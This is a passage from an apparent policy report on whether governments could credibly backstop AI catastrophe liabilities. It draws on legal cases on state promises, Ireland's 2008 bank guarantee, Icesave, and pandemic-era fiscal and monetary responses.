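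British courts have also limited when the government must keep its promises. In *Churchward v. The Queen* (1865), a shipowner had a contract to carry mail from Dover to the Continent, to be paid "out of moneys to be provided by Parliament". Parliament then expressly refused to provide money for him, and he lost his claim. The wording made Parliament's approval a condition of payment, much as "subject to the availability of appropriations" does in American law. In *The Amphitrite* (1921), Swedish shipowners relied on a wartime assurance that Britain would let their ship leave port. When officials held the ship anyway, the judge ruled that the government could not use a contract to restrict its freedom to act for the welfare of the state. He accepted that ordinary commercial contracts bind it.

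People can now sue the British government for breach of contract without special permission, but they cannot have its property seized if it fails to pay. Pool Re's unlimited guarantee from HM Treasury therefore depends more on politics than on law. Its members are large insurers, and a government that refused to pay them after a terrorist attack would struggle to sell any guarantee again. So far, this political pressure has been enough for insurers to rely on the guarantee.

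### Withheld money in 2025 and 2026

The American cases rest on the assumption that officials will spend the money Congress provides. In 2025 the Trump administration held back or cancelled large amounts of money that Congress had appropriated, including foreign aid and research grants. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits this practice, and the Government Accountability Office concluded that several agencies had violated the Act. The administration argued that the president has wide authority to decide how and when to spend.

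In late August 2025 the president asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The 1974 law lets an administration hold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, and much of this money would expire on 30 September, before the 45 days were up. The Supreme Court let the administration keep holding about $4 billion while the case continued. It found that the 1974 law probably prevented the aid groups from bringing their lawsuit.

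In two other emergency rulings that year, over grants for teacher training and medical research, the Court indicated that people who want money owed under a federal agreement should usually go to the Court of Federal Claims, where the health insurers won. But that court normally awards damages after the government has failed to pay, and can rarely order an agency to keep paying in the meantime.

The difference mattered in early 2026 to the builders of a rail tunnel under the Hudson River. The government had stopped reimbursing their costs, so they sued for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims. Construction stopped because they were short of cash. New York and New Jersey won an order more quickly from another federal court, and the government resumed payments.

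These disputes weaken the idea that money will be paid once Congress has appropriated it. They do not show that the government would refuse to pay a final court judgment, and none involved Treasury bonds. An insurer deciding whether to rely on a federal backstop would now have to consider that a hostile administration, as well as a hostile Congress, could block payment. It would probably want a signed contract that officials could not cancel at will.

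### Wording that would bind the government

The cases make it fairly easy to predict how American courts would treat different versions of an AI indemnity.

| Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| An official promises to cover all damages, with no statute behind the promise | No enforceable debt |
| Congress will take "whatever action" is needed, as in its nuclear pledge | No debt until Congress passes a new law |
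| The Treasury secretary "may" indemnify developers | No debt until the secretary signs a contract |
| The secretary "shall pay", subject to the availability of appropriations | A debt only as far as Congress provides money |
| The secretary "shall pay" valid claims between $20 billion and $1 trillion, whether or not Congress has appropriated money | An enforceable debt once the losses occur |
| The same words, with a signed contract that makes the government bear the risk of repeal | An enforceable debt, and damages if a later Congress changes the terms |

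The last version is the strongest, but it needs a permanent appropriation to cover whatever the premiums do not, which would avoid the problem with the Judgment Fund's rules. The statute should also let victims claim directly from the government. If only the developer held the indemnity and then went bankrupt, its other creditors might try to claim a share of the money.

This wording would have two drawbacks. Budget analysts would score the promise as direct spending, and Congress would lose flexibility. After a catastrophe that badly damaged the economy, Congress might have good reasons to pay injured people before companies, or to spend first on restoring electricity and water. But unless the statute set an order of priority in advance, a contract would give a company that had lost revenue the same legal claim as a family that had lost its home.

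### A court award in a crisis

Even the most strongly worded promise would not produce money quickly if the government contested it in court. The health insurers' program began in 2014, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2020. The savings banks lost their goodwill in 1989 and waited until 1996 for a ruling that the government was liable, and the amount of damages still had to be settled. After an AI catastrophe, the courts might face millions of claims at once, along with disputes about what the AI system had caused.

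Delay also reduces the value of the payment. The government would owe a fixed number of dollars, and it owes interest only where a law provides for it. If prices rose by 30 percent before victims received their share of $980 billion, that total would buy only what $754 billion buys today. A clause linking payments to inflation would help, though Perry's bond had a clause meant to protect him from a weaker dollar and he still received nothing extra. Victims could not easily raise cash by selling their claims, because federal law restricts the sale of claims against the government.

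A better design would pay part of each claim early. The health law in the *Sanford* case let officials send insurers estimated payments in advance and adjust them later to match actual costs. An AI statute could require the Treasury to pay, say, a fifth of each plausible claim within 60 days and settle the rest later. Some people would receive too much, and the government would have trouble recovering the excess.

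Early payments on $980 billion of claims would come to $196 billion in two months. Neither a statute nor the Judgment Fund can supply that cash. The Treasury would have to borrow most of it from investors who had just lived through the same catastrophe, and Congress might first have to raise the legal limit on federal debt.

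## Ireland's 2008 bank guarantee and the credit of a state that promises more than its income

Courts can order a government to pay, but the government still has to find the money. In September 2008 Ireland guaranteed bank debts worth about twice its annual GDP. It kept the promise, but the cost of supporting the banks helped ruin its own credit, and in November 2010 it had to ask the European Union and the IMF for loans.

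### The night of 29 September 2008

Irish banks had lent heavily on property and funded much of this lending with short-term debt that they had to keep renewing. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September, lenders grew reluctant to renew it. Anglo Irish Bank, the third-largest Irish-controlled bank, was the most exposed. On Monday 29 September its shares closed at €2.30, down from €4.28 the previous Friday, and officials concluded that it could not survive another day.

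That evening the heads of the two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, went to see the prime minister and the finance minister. They expected Anglo's collapse to start a run on their own banks. After meeting through the night, the government announced that it would guarantee nearly all the debts of six banks for two years.

Honohan, Donovan and colleagues (2010), in *The Irish Banking Crisis*, reconstructed these meetings for the finance minister. Patrick Honohan had become governor of the central bank after 2008. The central bank and the financial regulator had told ministers that the banks were short of cash but solvent, meaning that their assets were worth more than their debts. If that was true, a guarantee would be cheap, because lenders would stop withdrawing money and the state would never have to pay. Officials thought a large payout unlikely, but nobody tried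 to estimate one. The government's adviser, the investment bank Merrill Lynch, warned that a contingent liability of more than €400 billion would probably raise the state's borrowing costs.

Peter Nyberg, the Finnish financial expert who led a later official inquiry, reports in *Misjudging Risk* that the inquiry knew of no official record of the options the authorities put to ministers that night. In February 2008 a finance ministry presentation had ruled out an open-ended guarantee because of the risk to taxpayers. By April officials were adding that one might be unavoidable.

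Ministers had other ways to keep Anglo open. The central bank could have made it emergency loans, or the state could have lent to the banks from a fund of about €20 billion. Officials rejected both options, partly because either would have put public money at risk immediately. The guarantee required no cash that night, but it exposed the state to far larger potential losses.

### What the guarantee covered

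The covered debts came to €375 billion on 30 September, somewhat less than the advisers had estimated. Irish GDP that year was roughly €190 billion.

| Type of debt | Amount guaranteed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer deposits | €173.2 billion | 46% |
| Senior bonds and similar debt | €124.2 billion | 33% |
| Deposits from other banks | €49.1 billion | 13% |
| Bonds backed by specific assets | €15.8 billion | 4% |
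| Dated subordinated debt | €12.2 billion | 3% |
| Other | €0.7 billion | under 1% |

Subordinated debt was the hardest part of the guarantee to justify. Its holders earn more interest because they agree to take losses before other lenders. Merrill Lynch had assumed that the state would leave this debt out, and Honohan and colleagues could find no other government that guaranteed it during the crisis. Supporters of including it argued that many of these investors also owned Irish government bonds, so losses might make them less willing to lend to the state, but guaranteeing the banks also made those government bonds riskier.

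The state took on the risk of existing long-term bonds for almost no benefit. Their owners could not demand repayment until the bonds matured, so covering those bonds did little to stop the run either.

### From the guarantee to the IMF

The guarantee worked at first. Money returned to the banks within days, although Anglo never recovered most of the deposits it had lost. In November 2008 the central bank and the regulator assured the finance minister that the banks would remain solvent through 2011. Two months later the government nationalised Anglo.

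Ireland then set up an agency to buy the banks' bad property loans. The agency paid €31.8 billion for loans on which borrowers owed €74.4 billion, leaving the banks with a loss of €42.6 billion. The state had to replace the lost capital. It put €46.8 billion into the banks between March 2009 and the end of 2010, and another €20 billion after a further review in 2011. These figures come from *Net cost of banking stabilisation measures* (2022), by the Comptroller and Auditor General, the state auditor. The total of €66.8 billion is a little higher than the €64.1 billion in RTÉ's *How much did the bank bailout cost taxpayers* (2025), probably in part because the auditor counts €1.7 billion of shares that the state received in place of dividends.

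The first €46.8 billion that Ireland committed to its banks included €30.85 billion of promissory notes, which are written promises to pay over time. Counting the notes in full in 2010 pushed that year's government deficit above 30 percent of GDP. That November, Ireland sought loans from the EU, the IMF and several European governments, which came to €67.5 billion.

The banks caused only part of Ireland's fiscal crisis. The Oireachtas' *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found that the government had made lasting spending commitments that relied on taxes from a property boom. When property crashed, the state lost that revenue just as the banks needed rescuing. This made Ireland a correlated guarantor, meaning that the event that triggered its guarantee also reduced its ability to pay.

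The auditor put the net cost of the rescue at €45.7 billion by the end of 2021, including interest. That is about 24 percent of Ireland's 2008 GDP. Anglo and a smaller lender, Irish Nationwide, accounted for €37.3 billion of it. Interest on the remaining debt adds at least €0.7 billion a year.

This is still the latest official estimate, but it is probably somewhat out of date. The Star's *Ireland's bank bailout era draws to a close* (2026) reported in April that the state was selling its last major bank holding and was about €1.3 billion ahead on the three surviving banks. As The Journal has pointed out, the government's figures leave out interest on the money it borrowed. The auditor's figures for the same banks, also without interest, showed a shortfall of nearly €5 billion in 2021, so the state apparently got more for its shares than the auditor had assumed.

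The guarantee looks profitable in isolation. Banks paid €4.5 billion in fees for it, the state paid €1.1 billion in claims, and it later recovered €1.24 billion from the liquidators of the failed banks, leaving a surplus of about €4.6 billion. Claims were low because the state had put €66.8 billion into the banks, which then repaid their guaranteed creditors. The claims paid under an AI indemnity could likewise understate the state's losses if the government had rescued the developers separately.

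### How the risk moved from the banks to the state

Lenders to Anglo had depended on the bank's assets for repayment, but the guarantee let them collect from Irish taxpayers as well. It moved part of the loss on Anglo's bad loans to the state without making the loans worth any more.

The guarantee left existing holders of Irish government bonds worse off, because more creditors now had a claim on the same taxes. Suppose a state can raise at most €100 billion and owes €60 billion, so it can repay its bondholders in full. If it then has to pay €80 billion under a guarantee, it owes €140 billion and can pay each creditor only about 71 cents on the euro.

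The price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, reflects how investors judge this risk. Prices are quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so at 400 basis points, insuring €10 million of debt costs €400,000 a year. The guarantee cut the price of insuring Irish banks' debt overnight from about 400 basis points to 150. The price of insuring the Irish government's debt more than quadrupled within a month to over 100, and reached 400 within six months.

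Acharya, Drechsler and Schnabl (2014) tested in *A Pyrrhic Victory* whether the same thing happened across Europe. In their model, a government can pay for a bank rescue with higher taxes, which discourage companies from investing, or with extra debt that future taxes may not cover. Beyond some point, higher tax rates raise no more money. A government that already owes a lot may therefore let its credit weaken. This hurts the banks it has rescued, because they hold its bonds and depend on its guarantee.

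The economists used daily swap prices for 36 banks, and for the countries where they were based, from January 2007 to April 2011. They divided the data into three periods:

- Before the rescues, the price of insuring bank debt rose sharply while the price for governments stayed low. Day-to-day changes in the two were unrelated.
- During the rescues, from 26 September to 21 October 2008, the prices moved in opposite directions. A 10 percent rise in a government's price went with a 5.8 percent fall in the price for its banks.
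- After the rescues, they moved together. A 10 percent rise in a government's price went with a 0.9 percent rise for its banks.

The opposite movements are good evidence that risk passed from banks to governments, since bad economic news alone would usually raise both prices. The later joint movement is harder to interpret, because a weakening economy could hurt banks and governments at once. Acharya and colleagues therefore compared banks on the same day and adjusted for each bank's share price, because economic news should affect shareholders as well as lenders, while the guarantees mainly protected lenders. With these adjustments, the link between government and bank prices hardly changed, which suggests that the weaker guarantee was itself hurting the banks.

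This feedback was fairly small. Taken literally, the daily estimate implies that a fourfold rise in a government's swap price would raise its banks' swap prices by about 13 percent. That would have reversed only a small part of the Irish banks' initial gain. The study also found that governments with more debt before the crisis had higher swap prices in March 2010, but that result is based on only 15 countries.

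An AI catastrophe could start a similar loop. Insurers keep much of their money in government bonds, so if investors doubted that the United States could pay its $980 billion, insurers responsible for part of the first $20 billion would be weaker too.

### Pricing a guarantee as a put option

Irish officials had no estimate of what their guarantee was worth, but in finance theory a guarantee can be valued as a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price. The guarantee in effect lets lenders hand a failed bank's assets to the state in exchange for the full amount they are owed. If the bank owes €100, the state loses €10 when the assets are worth €90 and nothing when they are worth €110.

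The economist Robert Merton used this likeness in the 1970s to value deposit insurance and loan guarantees. With interest rates set to zero, the formula is:

P = D × N(−d₂) − V × N(−d₁)

d₁ = [ln(V/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

P is the value of the guarantee, D the debt, V the present value of the assets, T the number of years until the debt is due, and σ the volatility of the assets, or how much their value tends to vary over a year. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable falls below x.

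The table applies the formula to an invented bank that owes €100 in one year.

| Assets today | Volatility | Value of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| €105 | 5% | €0.45 |
| €105 | 10% | €2.06 |
| €95 | 5% | €5.39 |
| €95 | 10% | €6.89 |

If the banks' assets exceed their debts by 5 percent, a guarantee of €375 billion of debt is worth €0.45 per €100, or about €1.7 billion. If the assets fall short by 5 percent and nothing else changes, the guarantee is worth €5.39 per €100, or about €20 billion. Irish ministers were wrong about whether the banks' assets exceeded their debts. The example treats the six banks as one and ends after a year, so it is only a rough guide to what the real guarantee was worth.

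The table also shows why guarantees can encourage risk. Doubling the volatility of the healthier bank makes its guarantee more than four times as valuable. If the fee stays the same, the bank's owners gain from riskier lending, because they keep the profits while the state covers its creditors' losses. An AI developer that pays a fixed premium could gain in the same way from releasing a more dangerous model.

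The formula assumes that the guarantor always pays. If lenders expect the state to pay only 80 percent of what it owes, the guarantee is worth 80 percent as much to them. The Irish guarantee therefore became less reliable as the state's credit weakened, even though its wording stayed the same.

Option pricing would help less with an AI indemnity. The federal layer in the worked example pays the part of a loss between $20 billion and $1,000 billion. This is the same payoff as buying a call option on the loss with a strike price of $20 billion and selling another with a strike price of $1,000 billion. But Merton's formula needs market prices and a known volatility, which AI catastrophes lack. It also treats extreme outcomes as very rare, which is the assumption most in doubt here. Officials could use the formula to see how the premium should change with a developer's capital and risk, but not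 to set the premium.

### Iceland, where the banks were too big to save

Iceland's three main banks grew twentyfold in seven years and failed in October 2008. Their debts in foreign currencies alone exceeded $62 billion, several times the country's GDP. The government began to rescue the first bank, then realised it could not save all three. It moved domestic deposits into new banks and left foreign lenders with claims on the failed ones.

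The price of insuring Iceland's government debt had risen well above 1,000 basis points, as investors feared that the state would take on the banks' debts. It fell steeply once the state had refused to take on most of those debts, and by early 2011 it was below Ireland's. Acharya and colleagues treat this as a hint of what might have happened elsewhere if governments had not rescued their banks.

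The comparison supports their view that the rescues weakened governments' credit, but it does not show that Ireland should have copied Iceland. Iceland's economy shrank more than Ireland's, its currency collapsed and inflation rose sharply. It also had to borrow from the IMF, and it restricted the movement of money out of the country. Relative to GDP, its banks' losses were almost ten times as large as Ireland's, according to Honohan and colleagues, so it had less choice.

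### Icesave and an empty insurance fund

One of the failed banks, Landsbanki, had collected savings online in Britain and the Netherlands under the name Icesave. European rules required Iceland to have a deposit insurance scheme covering at least €20,000 per depositor. Icelandic law required the scheme's fund to hold only about 1 percent of guaranteed deposits. By March 2009, banks making up 93 percent of the commercial sector had failed, and the fund was far too small to cover their guaranteed deposits.

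Britain repaid its Icesave retail depositors in full, and the Netherlands repaid its own up to €100,000 each. According to Brussels Report, the two governments then demanded roughly €4 billion plus interest from Iceland, whose voters twice rejected repayment deals. The body that enforces European market rules in Iceland took the country to the EFTA Court, which hears such cases for Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein.

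In January 2013 Iceland won. Under the EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013), a state had to set up a scheme and supervise it, but did not have to pay depositors itself if the scheme ran out of money in a crisis as large as Iceland's. The judges gave these main reasons:

- The rules let depositors sue the scheme but did not mention suing the state.
- The banks were meant to pay for the scheme, and a duty on the state to cover any shortfall would have given them less reason to be careful.
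- The rules dealt mainly with the failure of single banks, not of a whole banking system.

The European Commission had argued that the guarantee would be ineffective if depositors could not rely on it when a bank failed. After the ruling, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells made a similar criticism in *A bunch of perfectly useless deposit-guarantee schemes will do*, calling the judgment worrying because it weakened deposit insurance. That is a fair criticism of the policy, since few savers would guess that an official guarantee depends on a fund holding 1 percent of deposits. But the judgment is persuasive as a reading of the law, because a duty that could bankrupt a state should be explicit. Later European rules do say that states "shall ensure" a set level of cover, though the court left open whether even that wording would apply however large the crisis.

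The enforcement body had also accused Iceland of discrimination, because domestic savers kept their money and foreign savers did not. The court rejected this claim too. Its summary, *Judgment in Case E-16/11 EFTA Surveillance Authority v Iceland (“Icesave”)* (2013), explains that Iceland had moved the domestic deposits before the insurance rules came into play. The enforcement body had also asked only for the €20,000 minimum, which would not have made foreign and domestic savers equal.

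A law that required AI developers to fund a $20 billion pool could leave victims in the same position as Icesave's depositors. If the pool ran out, they would have a valid claim against it but probably none against the Treasury, unless the law required the Treasury to pay. Foreign victims would be at particular risk, because a government short of money would be under pressure to help its own citizens first.

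### Was the Irish guarantee reckless?

Ireland's decision turned "private losses into public obligations", in the words of the economist Paul Krugman, quoted in Prospect's *How the Celtic tiger lost its roar*. The losses came from bad loans the banks had made before the guarantee. Ministers were deciding who would bear the cost, and whether a run would add to it.

Honohan and colleagues thought a bank run was a real danger. They expected that if Anglo had defaulted with nothing to protect the other banks, the main banks would have run out of cash within days. People and companies would have been unable to make ordinary payments, which would probably have cost tens of billions of euros. Given what officials believed about the banks' solvency, they concluded that some kind of broad guarantee was the best choice available.

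But ministers did not have to decide everything in one night. Emergency loans from the central bank might have kept Anglo open until the weekend, when the government could have nationalised it or consulted other countries. Nyberg agrees that buying time was worth considering, but warns that a hesitant response could have frightened lenders further. According to RTÉ, he also found that ministers with accurate information about the banks would "quite likely" have thought harder about a narrower guarantee and about taking over at least one bank.

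With hindsight, guaranteeing every bank except Anglo might have cost the least. Anglo and Irish Nationwide caused about three-quarters of the net cost that the auditor could trace to particular banks. But Honohan and colleagues point out that letting Anglo fail could have set off another panic like the one after Lehman. Excluding only the subordinated debt would have been safer but saved less. Holders of this debt at the three largest banks had already lost €5.1 billion by May 2010, mostly by selling their bonds back at a discount.

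So supporting the banks was defensible, but guaranteeing long-term and subordinated lenders without estimating the cost was not. The case also strengthens Trout and colleagues' argument for settling the terms of an AI backstop before a catastrophe. Irish officials had a few hours to decide whom to protect, and could set the banks' fees and conditions only after the state had made its promise.

### The same $980 billion from three governments

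Whether a state can afford a guarantee depends as much on the size of its economy as on the size of the guarantee. The table compares the federal layer in the worked example with three economies, using round figures for current GDP. The last column assumes the government borrows the whole sum at 3 percent.

| Guarantor | GDP | $980 billion as a share of GDP | Yearly interest as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
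| United States | $30 trillion | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Britain | $4 trillion | about 25% | 0.7% |
| Ireland | $0.7 trillion | 140% | 4.2% |

The United States could probably borrow $980 billion, although borrowing just after a catastrophe would cost more. For Britain, the bill would be about as large relative to GDP as the net cost of Ireland's bank rescue. Britain might manage it, since Ireland also had a collapsing property market and a large ordinary deficit, but investors would have good reason to demand higher interest. An Irish promise to pay the same amount would be almost worthless. Even the figure of 140 percent of GDP understates the burden on Ireland, because its GDP includes large profits that foreign companies book there and the state can tax only lightly. Ireland's statisticians instead use a measure of national income that is little more than half of GDP.

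Rating agencies try to account for such promises before a government has to pay. S&P considers what a banking crisis or failing public companies could cost relative to GDP, and can lower its assessment of a government's debt if the exposure is large. Moody's treats trouble in the banking system as one of the sudden events that could damage a government's credit. These methods deal mainly with banks and state-owned companies. An AI indemnity with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of costing 3.3 percent of GDP would probably have little effect on the US rating.

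Rating agencies also assess how much a government's support is worth to those relying on it. Moody's rated European banks both with and without the help it expected from their governments. Acharya and colleagues found that after the 2008 rescues, each one-step cut in a country's rating reduced the boost to its banks' ratings by about a third of a step. An insurer relying on a government's AI backstop would likewise have to monitor that government's credit for as long as the backstop lasted.

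The American promise also becomes less credible if people expect the government to ignore its own ceiling. Covering a $40 trillion loss in full would burden the United States nearly as much, relative to GDP, as the $980 billion would burden Ireland. However, the United States borrows in a currency that its own central bank can create, while Ireland in 2008 used the euro and could not print money to cover its debts.

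## Pandemic spending in 2020 and 2021 as a measure of what states can pay

Congress committed $5.1 trillion to the pandemic response in about a year, although the United States had made no promise before 2020 to pay for a pandemic. That is more than five times the government's maximum liability in the worked example. The pandemic is the best recent evidence of how much money a large state can raise in an emergency, and the inflation that followed shows one harm that raising it can cause.

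### Six laws

*Tallying Federal Funding for COVID-19* (Painter 2021), a briefing for Congress, collects CBO's estimates of how much each relief law would add to federal deficits over ten years.

| Law | Signed | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Act | 6 March 2020 | $8 billion |
| Families First Coronavirus Response Act | 18 March 2020 | $192 billion |
| CARES Act | 27 March 2020 | $1,721 billion |
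| Paycheck Protection Program and Health Care Enhancement Act | 24 April 2020 | $483 billion |
| Pandemic parts of the Consolidated Appropriations Act | 27 December 2020 | $868 billion |
| American Rescue Plan Act | 11 March 2021 | $1,856 billion |

The six estimates add up to $5.13 trillion, or about 25 percent of 2020 GDP. GAO's *COVID-19* (2025) gives $4.65 trillion, mainly because it leaves out some tax relief and extra spending on Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. The difference is about half the federal layer in the worked example.

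Political agreement on pandemic spending faded while the spending continued. The Senate passed the CARES Act by 96 votes to 0, but a year later it passed the American Rescue Plan by only 50 to 49. If an AI scheme needed a new vote for each round of payments, Congress might become less generous before victims with slow-developing illnesses or complicated claims were paid.

### Rich and poor states

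Pandemic spending and forgone taxes came to about $10.8 trillion worldwide, or 10.2 percent of world GDP, according to the database published with the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2021). Governments also offered $6.1 trillion in loans, guarantees and similar support. The often-quoted total of $16.9 trillion includes this support, even though loans may be repaid and governments may never have to pay on the guarantees.

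| Country | Spending and lost revenue, share of GDP | Loans, guarantees and similar support, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5% | 2.4% |
| Britain | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Germany | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Italy | 10.9% | 35.3% |
| India | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Nigeria | 2.4% | none listed |
| Bangladesh | 2.3% | 0.1% |

The American figure is mostly money that left the Treasury, and it makes up almost half of the world's total for spending and lost revenue. The Italian figure for guarantees is the maximum the government announced, and it had signed only about a quarter of them by the time of the count. Adding the columns makes Italy seem to have done more than the United States, but it counts announced guarantees the same as money spent.

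Nigeria's response was small even though its government owed only about 35 percent of GDP in 2020, compared with 134 percent for all levels of American government on the same IMF measure. Lizarazo, Piazza and colleagues at the IMF found that poor countries were increasingly short of lenders. The IMF estimates that rich countries and China took on more than 90 percent of the world's new public and private debt in 2020, and other developing countries only about 7 percent. Poor countries also collected less tax to begin with.

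A low debt-to-GDP ratio is therefore weak evidence that a state could honor an AI indemnity. Whether investors would still lend to it during a disaster matters more.

### Speed, fraud and error

In *The Effects of Pandemic-Related Legislation on Output*, CBO expected the four pandemic laws of March and April 2020 to add $2.3 trillion to the deficit by the end of that September. So the federal government can add more than twice the worked example's $980 billion to its deficit in about six months.

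The fastest program sent money to almost everyone below an income limit. The IRS already had most people's income records and many of their bank details, and it began paying about two weeks after the CARES Act became law. By early June 2020 it had sent 159 million payments worth more than $267 billion. The $196 billion of early payments suggested for the AI scheme is therefore realistic. But the IRS did not have to establish whether each person had suffered a loss or who had caused it.

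Programs that required more checks paid out more slowly. Many unemployed people waited weeks for benefits because old state computer systems could not handle the applications. Money for institutions also took longer to pay out. According to GAO, by the end of January 2021 the government had spent $1.9 trillion of the $3.1 trillion that Congress had provided by then.

Officials accepted weaker checks in return for speed, and the resulting fraud was expensive. GAO concludes that nobody will ever know its full extent, but that estimates indicate hundreds of billions of dollars. It estimates fraud in unemployment benefits at $100 billion to $135 billion. The Small Business Administration's inspector general identified more than $200 billion of potentially fraudulent business loans and grants, although the agency itself put the likely figure at $36 billion. By March 2025, prosecutors had charged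 at least 3,205 people over pandemic relief fraud and convicted 2,331.

If the higher estimates are right, fraudsters took about 7 percent of the money. The same share of $980 billion would be nearly $70 billion. Taxpayers bore the pandemic losses, but under a scheme with a ceiling, once valid claims exceed the available money, every dollar paid to a fraudster reduces the payments to real victims.

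Much of the rest went to people who did not need it. The Paycheck Protection Program gave small businesses about $800 billion in loans, which they did not have to repay if they spent the money mainly on wages. The economist David Autor and nine co-authors estimated in 2022 that only 23 to 34 percent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the remainder went to the businesses' owners and creditors. An indemnity should waste less this way because claimants would have to prove a loss, but proving it would take time.

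### Borrowing during a panic

The Treasury borrowed the money, including $2.75 trillion between April and June 2020. Just before that, the market it depended on had nearly stopped working.

Investors usually buy Treasury bonds when they are frightened, and in early March 2020 their buying pushed the interest rate on ten-year bonds down to about 0.5 percent. Then companies, foreign governments and investment funds all wanted cash at once, and they sold Treasuries because these were normally the easiest thing to sell. The banks and brokers that trade Treasuries could not absorb so many. By 18 March the ten-year rate had more than doubled to about 1.2 percent, even though the economy was collapsing, which would normally have pushed the rate down.

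The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responded by buying bonds. On 15 March it announced purchases of at least $500 billion of Treasuries and $200 billion of mortgage bonds, and eight days later it removed the limits. At the peak it bought about $75 billion of Treasuries a day. By mid-April it had bought more than $1 trillion of them, and trading had largely recovered.

The Federal Reserve kept buying Treasury securities for almost two more years. Its holdings of them rose from about $2.5 trillion in early March 2020 to $5.8 trillion in spring 2022, an increase equal to nearly two-thirds of the cost of the six pandemic relief laws. The Bank of England bought another £450 billion of bonds, almost all of them British government debt, and the European Central Bank's pandemic program bought about €1.7 trillion of assets. Lizarazo et al. credit such purchases with helping to hold down governments'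 borrowing costs.

Economists disagree about whether to call this monetary financing, which means paying for public spending with newly created central bank money. The Fed bought the bonds from investors, not from the Treasury, and said it was trying to steady markets and support the economy. But the Fed created money to buy trillions of dollars of bonds while the Treasury was selling trillions, so investors had to hold far fewer than they otherwise would have.

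The Fed also pays interest on most of the new money, which banks hold as reserves (deposits at the Fed). When the Fed raised interest rates above 5 percent to fight inflation, it paid banks more than its bonds earned and built up losses of more than $200 billion. Until it makes up those losses, it sends the Treasury little of the profit it normally hands over.

A government that had to raise $980 billion soon after an AI catastrophe might face a similar panic. The Fed could probably contain it if trading and payment systems still worked.

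### The government's budget constraint

Whatever a government spends, including interest, has to come from taxes, new borrowing or new money. With a catastrophe payment added, the constraint for one year is:

G + iB + X = T + ΔB + ΔM

G is ordinary spending, i is the average interest rate, B is existing debt, X is the payment to victims, and T is tax revenue. ΔB is new borrowing from the public, and ΔM is new central bank money.

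In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the U.S. federal government spent $7.4 trillion, including $1.05 trillion in interest, and collected $5.4 trillion (Ma, 2026, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*). It borrowed the other $2 trillion. Paying $980 billion in that year would have raised the deficit to $2.98 trillion, or about 9 percent of GDP, compared with close to 15 percent in 2020.

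A state that borrows in its own currency, unlike Ireland in 2008, can always balance this equation in money terms if its central bank cooperates, because the bank can make ΔM as large as needed. But new money does not create more doctors, building materials or electricity. If the state creates money faster than the economy can produce things to buy, prices rise.

Inflation reduces what a state's payment can buy, and no court would treat that loss as a default. American consumer prices rose about 14 percent between March 2021 and March 2023, so $980 billion paid at the end of that period would have bought only what $860 billion bought at the start.

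If payments were linked to inflation, the government could not shrink their real value by printing money, much as it cannot with a debt in a foreign currency. If the promised payments became too large, it would have to raise taxes, cut other spending or openly default.

### How far can new money go?

In *Functional Finance and the Federal Debt* (1943), the economist Abba Lerner argued that a government should judge its budget by its effect on the economy, whatever the size of the deficit. It should spend more or tax less when people are out of work, printing money if necessary, and raise taxes or cut spending when total spending exceeds what the economy can produce at current prices.

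Stephanie Kelton makes a similar argument in *The Deficit Myth* (2020), a popular account of modern monetary theory. She argues that a government that issues its own currency never needs to raise money before spending it, and that taxes serve mainly to make room for public spending by reducing what everyone else can buy. In her view, the limit on spending is inflation, which appears when the government and the public compete for too few workers and materials. Kelton would therefore ask whether the country had the hospitals and engineers to repair the damage from an AI catastrophe, and treat the $980 billion as secondary.

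The argument fits spring 2020 well, when unemployment reached 14.7 percent. It also implies that money would help less after a disaster that destroyed factories or killed many skilled people. Its weak point is political, because Lerner's rule requires a legislature to raise taxes quickly when prices start to rise. In 2021 and 2022, Congress left controlling inflation mostly to the Fed, which used interest rates.

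John Cochrane's *The Fiscal Theory of the Price Level* (2023) locates the limit in what people expect the government to do later. Investors hold government debt and money because they expect future primary surpluses, meaning taxes in excess of all spending other than interest. In simplified form:

(B + M) / P = present value of expected primary surpluses

P is the price level, and the surpluses are in real terms, so they measure the goods and services the government will be able to give up. If the government issues more debt and nobody expects higher taxes or lower spending to repay it, the right side stays the same. P then has to rise until the larger debt is worth no more than the old debt was.

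Federal debt held by the public is about $32.1 trillion. In the simplest version of the theory, leaving out M, payments that nobody expected the government to cover later would have these effects:

- Adding $980 billion would raise prices by about 3 percent.
- Adding $4.98 trillion, to cover everything above industry's share of a $5 trillion loss, would raise them by about 16 percent.
- Adding $39.98 trillion, to do the same after a $40 trillion loss, would raise them by about 125 percent. Victims would receive nearly $40 trillion in dollars with the buying power of about $18 trillion today, and existing bondholders would lose more than half of their wealth in bonds.

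Critics say the theory can explain almost any inflation after the fact, because nobody can observe what surpluses people expect. Japan's government owed more than 250 percent of GDP in 2020, yet it had struggled for decades to create any inflation. Cochrane replies that very low interest rates make distant surpluses worth more today, which would let a country carry more debt without inflation. The theory also suggests that the American position is fragile, because CBO projects primary deficits every year until at least 2036, and investors must therefore be counting on a policy change that Congress has not yet made.

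Eric Leeper and Todd Walker use the term "fiscal limit" for the point beyond which a government can no longer raise its surpluses, either because higher tax rates would bring in no more money or because voters would not accept them. Once a country reaches the limit, the central bank can lose control of inflation. Raising interest rates normally slows price rises, but it also adds to the government's interest bill, and if taxes don't cover the increase, the government has to borrow to pay it.

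Huixin Bi, an economist who has worked with Leeper, models the limit as a probability distribution instead of a single number, one that depends on tax rates, spending and productivity. This version seems the most useful for an AI backstop because a catastrophe that reduced productivity would lower the limit while raising debt. A government might discover that it had crossed the limit only when lenders demanded much higher interest rates.

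These economists agree that the United States could pay $980 billion. They disagree about how soon prices would rise, which matters little for a payment of $980 billion but a great deal for one of $40 trillion.

### How much the spending raised prices

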